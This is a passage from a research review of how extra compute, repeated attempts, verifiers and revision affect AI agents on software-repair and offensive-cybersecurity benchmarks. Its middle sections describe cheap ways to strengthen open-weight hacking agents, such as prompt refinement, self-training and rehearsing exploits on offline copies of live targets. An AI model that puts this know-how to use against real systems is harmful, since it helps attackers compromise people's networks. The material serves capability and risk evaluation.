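This verifier was also more lenient on easy issues. Its AUC for separating correct from incorrect attempts was 0.79 across the whole benchmark and 0.75 among attempts at the same issue. This supports the earlier suspicion that a pooled AUC overstates how well a verifier can choose among attempts at a single issue.

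Agents may be unable to solve some issues even with a perfect verifier. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 systems with published results, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of the systems. Each system was different and had one submission, so these results do not show what one agent would solve in 175 attempts. They also do not show that the 26 issues are impossible to solve, because the benchmark's tests may have rejected correct patches.

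### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Coverage figures rely on a benchmark's hidden tests as an oracle verifier, but those tests are sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (11.3%) had flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same patch. For 30 of them, the results varied even with the developers' own fix. In two other issues, the code handles Python sets, which have no fixed order. The developers' fix sorts the items, but some of the model's patches do not, so they pass only when the items happen to be in the expected order.

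Brown and colleagues limited the effect by running the flaky tests 11 times on each patch and using the majority result. They also recalculated the curve without the 34 issues and found the same trend, so flaky tests did not cause the rise in coverage with more attempts.

Tests that consistently accept a wrong patch are a separate problem. *UTBoost* (2025), which generated additional tests for SWE-bench, found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as correct. Such errors inflate coverage more than they inflate single-attempt scores. Suppose an agent cannot fix a bug, but the hidden tests accept 1% of its wrong patches. The benchmark then has a 1% chance of counting the bug as fixed after one attempt and a 92% chance after 250. The 56% coverage that Brown and colleagues reported at 250 attempts may therefore be somewhat too high, even though their check rules out flaky tests as the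 main cause.

Other tests reject correct work. Of the CodeContests competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues used, 122 came with known correct Python solutions. For 35 of these problems, the tests rejected at least one of those solutions. Some of the problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. An agent that makes many attempts at such a problem is partly guessing which valid output the tests accept.

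In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it had created less than two years earlier to exclude faulty issues. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 issues that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 issues, so at least 16% of the benchmark has faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the issues.

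Later work supports the second finding. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by giving them an issue's identifier and small parts of its description, without access to the code. Human experts judged whether the answers contained details that the prompt had not revealed. Every model showed signs of prior exposure on more than 65% of issues and could recall parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

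They then disguised the repositories without changing the code's behaviour. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code near the bug. The class `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. These changes lowered single-attempt scores by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect. The same disguises did not lower scores on issues created after the models' release. The loss on SWE-bench Verified therefore seems to come from the models no longer recognising code they remembered, not from the code being harder to read.

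A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor estimate of how many bugs an agent would fix in a private codebase. Comparisons between ways of choosing among the same attempts are more reliable, because every method benefits equally from what the model has memorized. But the size of the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar code, where p is probably lower, and so is the ceiling. With the tests from the first example, a fall in p from 30% to 20% lowers the ceiling from 89% to 82%.

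### Recovering part of the loss

One way to recover some of the gain lost to verifier errors is to measure the errors first. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot on tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task. It estimates p, t and f from the pilot, predicts success for each combination of models, number of attempts and threshold, and picks the best combination within the budget.

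On the SWE-bench Verified attempts, SPLIT came within 0.33 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. A fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short, and using no verifier fell 3.58 points short. When SPLIT used one average error rate for all issues instead of letting the rates differ between issues, it fell 2.36 points short, almost as much as the fixed threshold. Submitting the highest-scoring attempt did better than any fixed threshold, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. A threshold is most useful to someone who wants the option of submitting nothing.

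The pilot has to resemble the real work. When Iyengar tried to predict the coverage of the 175 published systems from small pilots of the oldest ones, every method's forecast was far too low. The longest test with repeated attempts by one repair agent had only 16 attempts per issue beyond the pilot, because no public record with more attempts was available. The formula's predictions for selection among hundreds of attempts by a coding agent are therefore untested.

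A second approach combines many weak verifiers. Weaver, introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025), uses 33 open reward models and language-model judges. It converts each score into a vote for or against an answer, discards the least useful verifiers, and weights the remaining votes according to each verifier's estimated accuracy.

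Weaver estimates those accuracies mostly without knowing the right answers. If two verifiers make independent mistakes, how often they agree depends only on their accuracies and on the share of answers that are correct. Weaver estimates that share from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions, then finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of verifiers agrees.

With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, the average results on four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions were as follows:

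| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
| Ten top-ranked reward models, equal weights | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Oracle verifier (coverage) | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about 80% of the difference between one answer and full coverage, compared with half to two thirds for the coding verifiers in the previous section. Weighting the verifiers equally added almost nothing, so the gain came from the choice of weights and not just from using more verifiers.

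It is unclear how far this applies to coding agents, since none of the four sets involves them. Weaver's calculation also assumes that verifiers err independently, while the judges in Iyengar's analysis often accepted the same wrong answers. When Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to select among answers from an older Llama model, the selected answer was correct for up to 93% of mathematics problems but only about 43% of GPQA questions, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset, but with a newer Llama model. They also found that Weaver had trouble with very hard mathematics problems, where few of the answers were correct.

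Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute for someone using their own hardware, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and runs on one GPU. They trained a separate model for each kind of question, so a user with a new task would first have to run the full set of verifiers on some examples.

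Stopping at the first accepted attempt saves attempts without changing the ceiling. That attempt is as likely to be correct as one picked at random from the accepted attempts. In the example with a 67% ceiling, a user who stops there needs 7.4 attempts on average instead of 50, with the same chance of success.

The user can then use the saved attempts on tasks where the verifier has not yet accepted an attempt. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, using success and error rates measured for real models and tests. Stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success rate. A version that moved the saved attempts to unsolved problems and could switch models solved 0.56 percentage points more of the problems than the fixed plan. The gain was small because most of the problems were too hard for any of the models, and the tests rarely accepted a wrong program.

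## Exploitation tasks, where a successful attempt can prove itself

Verifier errors limit how much extra attempts help in software repair, but in many security tasks the verifier makes almost no errors. When an agent recovers a hidden flag, decrypts a message into readable text or gains access to an account, the result itself shows that the attempt worked, so the user doesn't have to write tests, train a verifier or take a vote among the attempts.

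This matters most on hard tasks. Suppose an agent repairs a bug correctly in 1% of attempts, and the tests accept 90% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones. Only about 15% of the accepted patches are correct, so more attempts can't raise the user's success rate above 15%. An agent that captures a flag in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300 (1 − 0.99^N for N attempts). The user can also stop at the first success.

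*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* gives this as one of two reasons to expect attackers to spend heavily on computing. The other is that ransomware alone earns them an estimated $1 billion or more a year. The study measures how much a small budget can improve an open-weight agent.

### Five ways to improve an agent

The agent was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in a scaffold built for capture-the-flag challenges. The researchers assumed the attacker had no access to a stronger model, outside information or expert help, so every improvement had to come from the agent's own attempts and the feedback on them. They used the InterCode-CTF, Cybench and NYU CTF benchmarks. NYU CTF has 200 challenges from a university competition. They split the 90 usable InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing.

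The first experiments varied the number of attempts from 1 to 10 and the maximum number of rounds per attempt from 10 to 30, where a round is one action and its result. Raising either number improved results on all three benchmarks, with diminishing returns. Extra rounds often didn't help because the agent got stuck repeating the same command.

The other three methods change the agent between attempts or before the attack:

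- **Prompt refinement.** After a failed attempt, the model reads the record and writes a short note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The next attempt starts with this advice. On the InterCode-CTF test tasks, this solved more than plain resampling did with the same number of attempts, for one extra model call each time.
- **Self-training.** The researchers ran the agent once on the development tasks and fine-tuned the model on its 33 successful attempts. After five passes through this data, the model beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. After ten passes, it had a higher pass@1 on the development tasks, but its attempts were less varied and its pass@k was lower at larger k on both sets.
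- **Workflow refinement.** The same model redesigns the scaffold, including how the agent plans and uses its tools, based on how well earlier versions did on the development tasks. This found a better workflow, but results varied a lot between versions.

The researchers then compared all five methods on the InterCode-CTF test tasks with a budget of 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s:

| Method | What changes | What 8 GPU-hours allow |
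|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| More rounds | Length of each attempt | 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | Advice in the prompt | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | The model's parameters | Training, then up to 3 attempts |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffold | Redesign, then up to 3 attempts |

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the tasks with one attempt of 20 rounds. Prompt refinement gave the largest gain, raising the success rate by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 81%. The whole budget cost less than $36 at cloud rental prices, or about $1 per task.

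A reliable success signal also allows more attempts within the same budget. Testing the self-trained model on the 36 tasks took 1.12 GPU-hours, so 33 full passes would take about 37 GPU-hours. The estimated 33 attempts presumably fit into 8 hours because the agent skips tasks it has already solved.

The gain is eight or nine more tasks on a small, high-school-level test set. The development tasks came from the same platform as the test tasks, so self-training and workflow refinement might help less against unfamiliar targets. Repeated sampling and prompt refinement don't depend on that similarity. The researchers recommend that risk assessments keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the success rate stops improving.

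### Resettable environments and live targets

Repeated sampling needs an environment that can be reset, and not every target provides one. An attacker can analyse a program file or try to crack a password hash on their own computer as often as they like, and the study calls this kind of environment non-stateful. It calls an environment stateful when failed attempts can affect later ones. For example, a live login page may lock the account after several failures, and a failed attack on a website may get the attacker's address blocked.

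Against a live target, the first attempt may be the only one that counts. The agent also can't undo a bad step, so a longer attempt is less useful than it would be in a resettable environment. Prompt refinement isn't available because it relies on failed attempts at the same target, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand.

The researchers represented this case by measuring pass@1 on the same InterCode-CTF tasks. Raising the limit on rounds helped up to 40 rounds, which used 2.53 GPU-hours. Self-training used 7.1 GPU-hours, including the test, and each workflow redesign used about 2. These results measure how much preparation improves a single attempt, but the tasks had no defenders who might notice the agent, so success against a monitored network could be much lower.

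An attacker can sometimes copy a live target and practise on the copy, which can be reset between attempts. The study assumes that attackers may gather information about a target and reproduce its behaviour offline. This is easiest when the target runs open-source software, since anyone can install the same version. The attacker can then develop an exploit over many attempts on the copy and try it once on the real system. The chance of success still depends on how closely the copy matches the target's configuration and defences, and the study did not test this effect.

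### Fine-tuned open models on capture-the-flag challenges

Attempts at capture-the-flag challenges are harder to collect for training than attempts at software repair, because organisers often shut the challenges down after a competition. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the challenges. They gathered 6,188 solutions that competitors had published and used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in two roles. One copy played the competitor without seeing the solution. The other used the solution to imitate the computer's responses and sometimes gave hints.

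They kept simulated attempts that ended with the correct flag and passed further checks, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 9,464 of them. The table shows success rates with a single attempt, before and after training:

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% → 64.8% | 1.6% → 6.3% | 5.0% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% → 73.6% | 2.6% → 9.9% | 12.5% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% → 82.4% | 4.7% → 13.5% | 5.0% → 17.5% |

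The fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model achieved roughly the same success rate on InterCode-CTF with one attempt as the older Qwen2.5 agent did with prompt refinement. This comparison is only rough because the scaffolds and the selection of tasks differ.

Zhuo and colleagues also measured pass@k for the two smaller models, from one to five attempts. The fine-tuned versions scored higher than the originals at every k on all three benchmarks. On NYU CTF, a second attempt raised the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model's score from 7.7% to 9.6% and the original's from 2.0% to 3.0%. The single-attempt scores differ slightly from those in the table above because these figures come from random sampling, while the table uses the models' most probable tokens.

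The curves for the fine-tuned models flatten towards five attempts. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the first few attempts already capture most of the useful lines of reasoning, but five attempts are too few to establish this, since coverage curves normally flatten. Five attempts are also too few to rule out a loss of variety from fine-tuning, which appeared in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

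Training for software repair did not carry over to security. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen2.5 model trained as a repair agent, solved an average of 12.7% of tasks across the three benchmarks, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 23.2%. It reached 26.3% after fine-tuning on the simulated attempts. An open model's SWE-bench score is therefore a poor guide to its ability to exploit software.

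### Extra computing for attack and for investigation

By 2026, an open-weight model given enough compute came close to the best closed model on Cybench. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave each model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges and capped the spending on each attempt. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, they also rescored the completed attempts, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures.

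| Model | Limit per attempt | Average success rate | Refusals in 117 attempts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $42.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $48.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $30.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $94.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $1.55 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0.0% | 117 | $1.64 |

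GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Flash by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 15.4. DeepSeek used many more tool calls to reach its score, averaging 145 per attempt compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and some of its solutions took more than 800. It also cost slightly more in total at hosted-service prices. The last two rows mostly reflect refusals by closed models rather than a lack of ability.

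The extra money in this experiment paid for longer attempts rather than more attempts. The success rates are averages over three attempts, so the share of tasks solved by at least one of the three is probably higher.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik and colleagues also tested the models on a defensive task, the first version of Splunk's Boss of the SOC. The agent searches a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9% of the available points. The 95% interval for this change is −4.9 to +6.9 points, so the true effect could be a modest gain or a loss. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, and made 603 tool calls in total, while DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 at the lower limit.

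Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents use a larger budget. On Cybench, it gives an agent more chances to recover from a false start. In the log investigation, agents often kept searching after they had already missed the important piece of evidence. Verification probably matters too, because an agent that finds a flag usually recognises it, but a plausible answer about an intrusion looks much the same whether it is right or wrong. Each wrong answer in the log investigation also reveals a hint that reduces the points for a later correct one.

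The defensive result has two other possible explanations. Each attempt was limited to 250 messages, which cut off 8 of 93 attempts at the lower spending limit and 14 at the higher one, and this may have hidden some of the benefit of the higher limit. The questions and answers are also public, so models may remember some answers and gain less from more searching. GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% without access to the logs or any other tool.

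The contrast is between two kinds of task and does not apply to everything attackers and defenders do. Defenders also have tasks with a clear success signal, such as reproducing a reported vulnerability to confirm that it is real.

### What a crash proves

CyberGym turns that defensive task into a benchmark, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from open-source projects. In the main setting, the agent gets the source code and a description of the flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. The benchmark runs the input on the vulnerable and patched versions of the program and counts a success if only the vulnerable one crashes. *CyberGym* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in success rates between vulnerabilities from before and after the tested models' training cutoffs, so memorization seems to have mattered less than it does on SWE-bench Verified.

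A crash is objective, but it doesn't identify the flaw that caused it. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran the open-weight model GLM-5.3 once on every task and examined its final inputs:

| Effect of the final input | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vulnerable version crashes, from the intended flaw | 1,187 | 78.8% |
| Only the vulnerable version crashes, from another flaw | 89 | 5.9% |
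| Only the vulnerable version crashes, cause unclear | 10 | 0.7% |
| Both versions crash | 149 | 9.9% |
| No crash, or no input submitted | 72 | 4.8% |

The benchmark counts the first three rows as successes, which gives 85.3%. One of the 89 cases targeted HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. The model's input triggered a bug caused by a missing check, in a different part of the library from the reported flaw. The input passed because the patched version also contained an unrelated fix for that bug.

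Someone investigating a flaw that has no patch yet can't compare patched and unpatched versions and sees only whether the program crashes. In this run, 1,435 inputs crashed the vulnerable version, and 84% of them did so through the intended flaw. A crash is therefore an imperfect verifier for a developer who wants to confirm a particular bug report. An attacker may not care which flaw an input triggers, as long as the flaw is useful.

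The verifier can also reject correct work. Of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions, 20 triggered the intended flaw in the vulnerable one. Ding and Wu found that 22.4% of tasks had inconsistent materials, most often because the patched version still contained a flaw that fit the description. These figures are estimates, because a language model classified the cause of the crash in nearly all the cases where an automatic comparison of crash reports was not enough, and nobody has independently checked its classifications.

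An input that triggers the right flaw may still be far from a working attack. Many crashes only stop the program, while a serious exploit gives the attacker control over it. The ExploitBench benchmark divides this progress into 16 steps in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes tests in which a model got no further than reproducing vulnerabilities until it was fine-tuned on exploitation. Fine-tuning moved it towards limited forms of control specific to one target, but it still did not achieve general forms of control or full control.

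ExploitBench checks each of these steps automatically, so a stricter definition of success need not make verification harder. It mainly makes each attempt less likely to succeed. A high CyberGym score is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts an agent would need to take over a program.

The flag in a capture-the-flag challenge is a string whose only purpose is to prove that someone broke in, and real systems rarely contain one. Some real goals have equally clear signs of success, such as logging in as an administrator or decrypting a file. With other goals, such as remaining undetected, an attacker may have no sign of how the attempt is going until it has failed.

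Crash checks work outside benchmarks. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a system built on open-weight models found five previously unreported vulnerabilities in four projects. Two were buffer overflows, in which a program accesses memory outside the area reserved for its data. The other three were memory leaks, which usually waste memory without giving an attacker control.

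### Several runs on real vulnerabilities

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated runs of local models on ten CyberGym tasks. Twelve configurations of Qwen models each ran three times on every task, using a single GPU with 96 GB of memory. Each run lasted up to two hours, and the agent could test any number of inputs.

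The agents succeeded in 211 of 360 runs (59%), but two of the ten tasks were nearly trivial because almost any input, even an empty file, triggers the flaw. Without those two, the success rate falls to 50%. On the four hardest tasks, it was 19% (27 of 144 runs).

The published results for those four tasks also show what three runs gain over one:

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once |
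|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0 of 12 | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 1 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 4 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 4 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion, 8-bit | 8 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The last model succeeded in two thirds of its runs and solved each of the four tasks at least once in three runs. The 8-bit version stores the parameters less precisely and generates text nearly twice as fast. The full-precision version ran out of time in all six runs on the two hardest tasks. With only four tasks and three runs of each, one lucky run can change coverage by 25 percentage points, so the table illustrates the effect but can't be used to extrapolate to more runs.

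The first input an agent tested in a run was the most likely to work, succeeding in 48.5% of the runs that tested at least one. When it failed, the second succeeded 14.8% of the time, and each later one about 3% of the time. The drop is partly because later inputs come mostly from harder tasks, but another cause is visible in the records of individual runs.

The model identified the faulty function in almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failed ones. The difficulty was building a valid input file. One task, on the image-processing program GraphicsMagick, needed a file that began with the correct marker for its format. Twelve of the 16 runs that used the right marker from the start succeeded, compared with three of the 20 that started with the wrong one and succeeded after correcting it.

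One of the failed runs tested 243 different files, all with the wrong marker, so the program rejected every one before reaching the faulty code. The verifier correctly reported each failure but not its cause. Another run of the same model used the right marker from the start and succeeded with its eighth file.

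## Longer attempts and revision compared with more attempts

The GraphicsMagick run that tested 243 files with the wrong marker would probably have gained more from a fresh start than from more time. Other attempts fail because the agent runs out of tokens while it is still making progress. A user with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on many short attempts, on fewer long ones, or on a sequence in which each attempt builds on the last. Researchers describe separate attempts as parallel spending, and long attempts and sequences as serial spending.

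The best split depends on why attempts fail. In this invented example, a user has 6 million tokens for each of three tasks:

| What decides success | Six separate attempts of 1 million | Two separate attempts of 3 million | Six attempts of 1 million in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first choice of approach, which is right 20% of the time | 74% | 36% | 74% |
| More than 2 million tokens of unbroken work; 40% of attempts with 3 million succeed | 0% | 64% | 0% |
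| Learning from failure: one try per million tokens, with a 5% chance at first and 10 points more after each failure the agent has seen | 26% | 63% | 90% |

On the first task, the agent learns nothing from its failures, so only the number of fresh starts matters. On the second, every short attempt runs out of tokens, so a sequence would help only if each attempt passed its unfinished work to the next. On the third, a long attempt has room for three tries, and the agent can learn from its mistakes within that attempt, but in a sequence it learns from the mistakes in every earlier attempt.

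If p(b) is the chance that an attempt succeeds within b tokens, then k separate attempts that share a budget B succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k.

If the chance of finishing with the next token stays constant during an attempt, splitting a fixed token budget into more attempts doesn't change the chance of success. Longer attempts work better if that chance rises as the agent builds on its work, while starting again works better if it falls, for example because the agent is stuck.

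Long attempts also use tokens faster, because the model normally processes the whole record of the attempt again at every step. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step processes about 5 million tokens in one attempt of 100 steps, but only 0.55 million in ten attempts of ten steps. For this reason, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) keeps the size of the context window fixed when it divides exactly 100 million tokens among different numbers of sessions. Many scaffolds limit token use through context compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

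### Long attempts at cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular studied long attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens allowed per attempt, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to the maximum of 50 million.

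Newer models gained more than older ones. Many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of the task's state, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly over many steps. Since November 2025, leading models have productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. AISI could not measure precisely how much of this came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

One reason for the slow, steady growth is that tasks differ in how much work they need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the token count grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's longest example is The Last Ones,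 a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A success rate that rises with the token budget does not by itself show that long attempts are a better use of tokens than repeated short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every task had the same 5% chance, 25 short attempts would use the same 50 million tokens and solve 72% of tasks. But if the extra successes come from tasks that no short attempt can finish, those 25 attempts would add little.

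Irregular's measure for choosing a limit is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, cost per success first fell as the budget per attempt grew, because more attempts finished, and later rose as agents continued with approaches that weren't working. The budget at which it is lowest suggests when to stop an attempt and start another.

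### One budget, one attempt or ten

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares longer attempts and revision with more attempts. It covers 12 models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Six of them attempted five benchmarks, and the paper also reuses AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones.

The tests on the five benchmarks differed from the usual conditions in three ways. Each attempt had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, the record was compacted when it passed 130,000 tokens, and the agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the rest it learned only that the system had saved the answer.

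McFadyen and colleagues then used the same attempts to calculate the results of dividing one total budget among one, two, five or ten attempts:

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
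| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 0.2 million |
| HealthBench (medical questions, no tools) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 0.02 million |

On the two benchmarks without tools, separate attempts score higher than one long attempt at all but the smallest total budgets, because an answer takes little work. On the other three, one long attempt scores higher until the total budget is large enough for ten attempts of reasonable length. The FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks, so its difference of 2.8 points is about a third of a task.

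The ten-attempt column reports coverage, which assumes an oracle verifier. The one-attempt column is also generous, since it counts a task as solved if any submission was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting this way makes no difference when the agent gets no feedback, because the models kept a correct patch once they found it. A user choosing among ten patches would lose some coverage to verifier errors, and a small loss could erase the 2.8-point lead. For someone without reliable tests, one long attempt is probably better for software repair at these budgets.

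Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget across attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench.

Longer attempts eventually stop helping too, at a point that varies widely between benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million tokens (the top of the range in published tests) to 30 million added only 0.3 points. More than 90% of unsolved attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

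McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps most when agents can use it to search, revise and check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. This is their interpretation of differences between benchmarks, and they did not run the same tasks with and without the means to check. HealthBench fits the explanation, since larger budgets barely helped. Humanity's Last Exam fits less well, because it offers no tools and larger budgets still added 8.3 points, even without feedback.

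The experiment with feedback gives some further support. When agents learned whether an answer was correct, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points instead of 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and by 16.0 instead of 12.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The feedback made no significant difference to success on TerminalBench or FrontierMath, where agents can test much of their work themselves.

### How open models waste long attempts

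A weaker open model may spend much of a long budget repeating itself. Pan and colleagues counted an attempt as stuck in a loop if the agent took the same action three times in a row. They measured this for Qwen2.5-Coder models in the OpenHands scaffold, before and after fine-tuning on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Model size | SWE-bench Verified, before | After | SWE-bench Lite, before | After |
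|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.6% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| 14 billion | 32.1% | 21.3% | 31.7% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 29.4% | 23.8% | 16.7% | 18.1% |

Fine-tuning reduced loops in every case except the largest model on SWE-bench Lite. That model's average attempt grew from 15.5 to 29.3 turns, which gave it more opportunities to get stuck in a loop. On SWE-bench Verified, its loop rate fell by 5.6 points while its success rate rose by 13.6 points, so the training must have improved more than the loop rate.

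A loop probably persists because the model predicts its next action from the record. Once the record contains the same command and error several times, another repetition becomes likely. Pan and colleagues used a temperature of 0, and some randomness might have broken some of these loops. More tokens alone would mostly have produced more repetitions.

Agents can also waste effort when they lose context. When the record becomes too long for the model to read, the scaffold has to delete or summarise part of it, and the agent may then repeat a search or command that failed much earlier. Pan and colleagues' measure counts only consecutive repetitions, so it is unclear how often open models fail this way. A scaffold that requires less planning can reduce both problems, which may partly explain why Qwen2.5-Coder, before fine-tuning, did much better in Moatless Tools than in OpenHands.

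Newer open models can use much longer attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. GLM-5.2 progressed about as efficiently as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

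Kimi K3, released a month later, got further. In a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), the model reached step 17 on average within 100 million tokens and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most reliable closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. Kimi K3's single success is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows how long attempts and repeated attempts can combine, since the attack needed a long attempt and the model needed several to succeed once. The simulated network had no active defenders, so failed attempts carried no penalty.

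### Training an open model to revise its patches

*Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to improve its own earlier patches. Its method, EvoScale, uses a pipeline that finds the relevant files and then writes patches without running code. The model writes a batch of patches, receives several of them in its next prompt, and writes a new batch.

Ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the model to do this. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained it on prompts that contained earlier patches of mixed quality, with a stronger model's reasoning and the developers' fix as the target. The model then improved from round to round, but only if a reward model picked the better patches for each new prompt. Reinforcement learning removed that requirement by rewarding improvement:

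reward = R(new patch) − R(earlier patch) − λ·F(new patch),

where R is the patch's score, F is a penalty for badly formatted output and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the earlier patch scores 0.3 and the new one 0.7, the model earns 0.4 before any penalty. Another patch that scores 0.7 would then earn nothing. Over several rounds, these differences add up to the last score minus the first, so the model can learn from single steps without generating whole sequences during training.

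Zeng and colleagues prove that scores never fall from one round to the next, but the proof assumes a model that always writes the highest-scoring patch available. A higher score also does not guarantee a correct patch.

In one example, a function in xarray, a Python data library, could not sum values over several dimensions when the user set a minimum count. Five patches corrected the calculation but left in place a check that stopped the function before it reached that calculation. The next patch removed the check. The model's written reasoning had contained praise for all five patches but no mention of the check, so it doesn't explain how the model found the fix.

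The results on SWE-bench Verified compare well with those of Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, the open model that used up to 500 patches per issue:

| Model | Patches per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Satori-SWE-32B | 1 | 35.8% |
| | 10 | 38.9% |
| | 25 | 40.2% |
| | 50 | 41.6% |
| Llama3-SWE-RL-70B | 80 | 37.0% |
| | 160 | 40.0% |
| | 500 | 41.0% |

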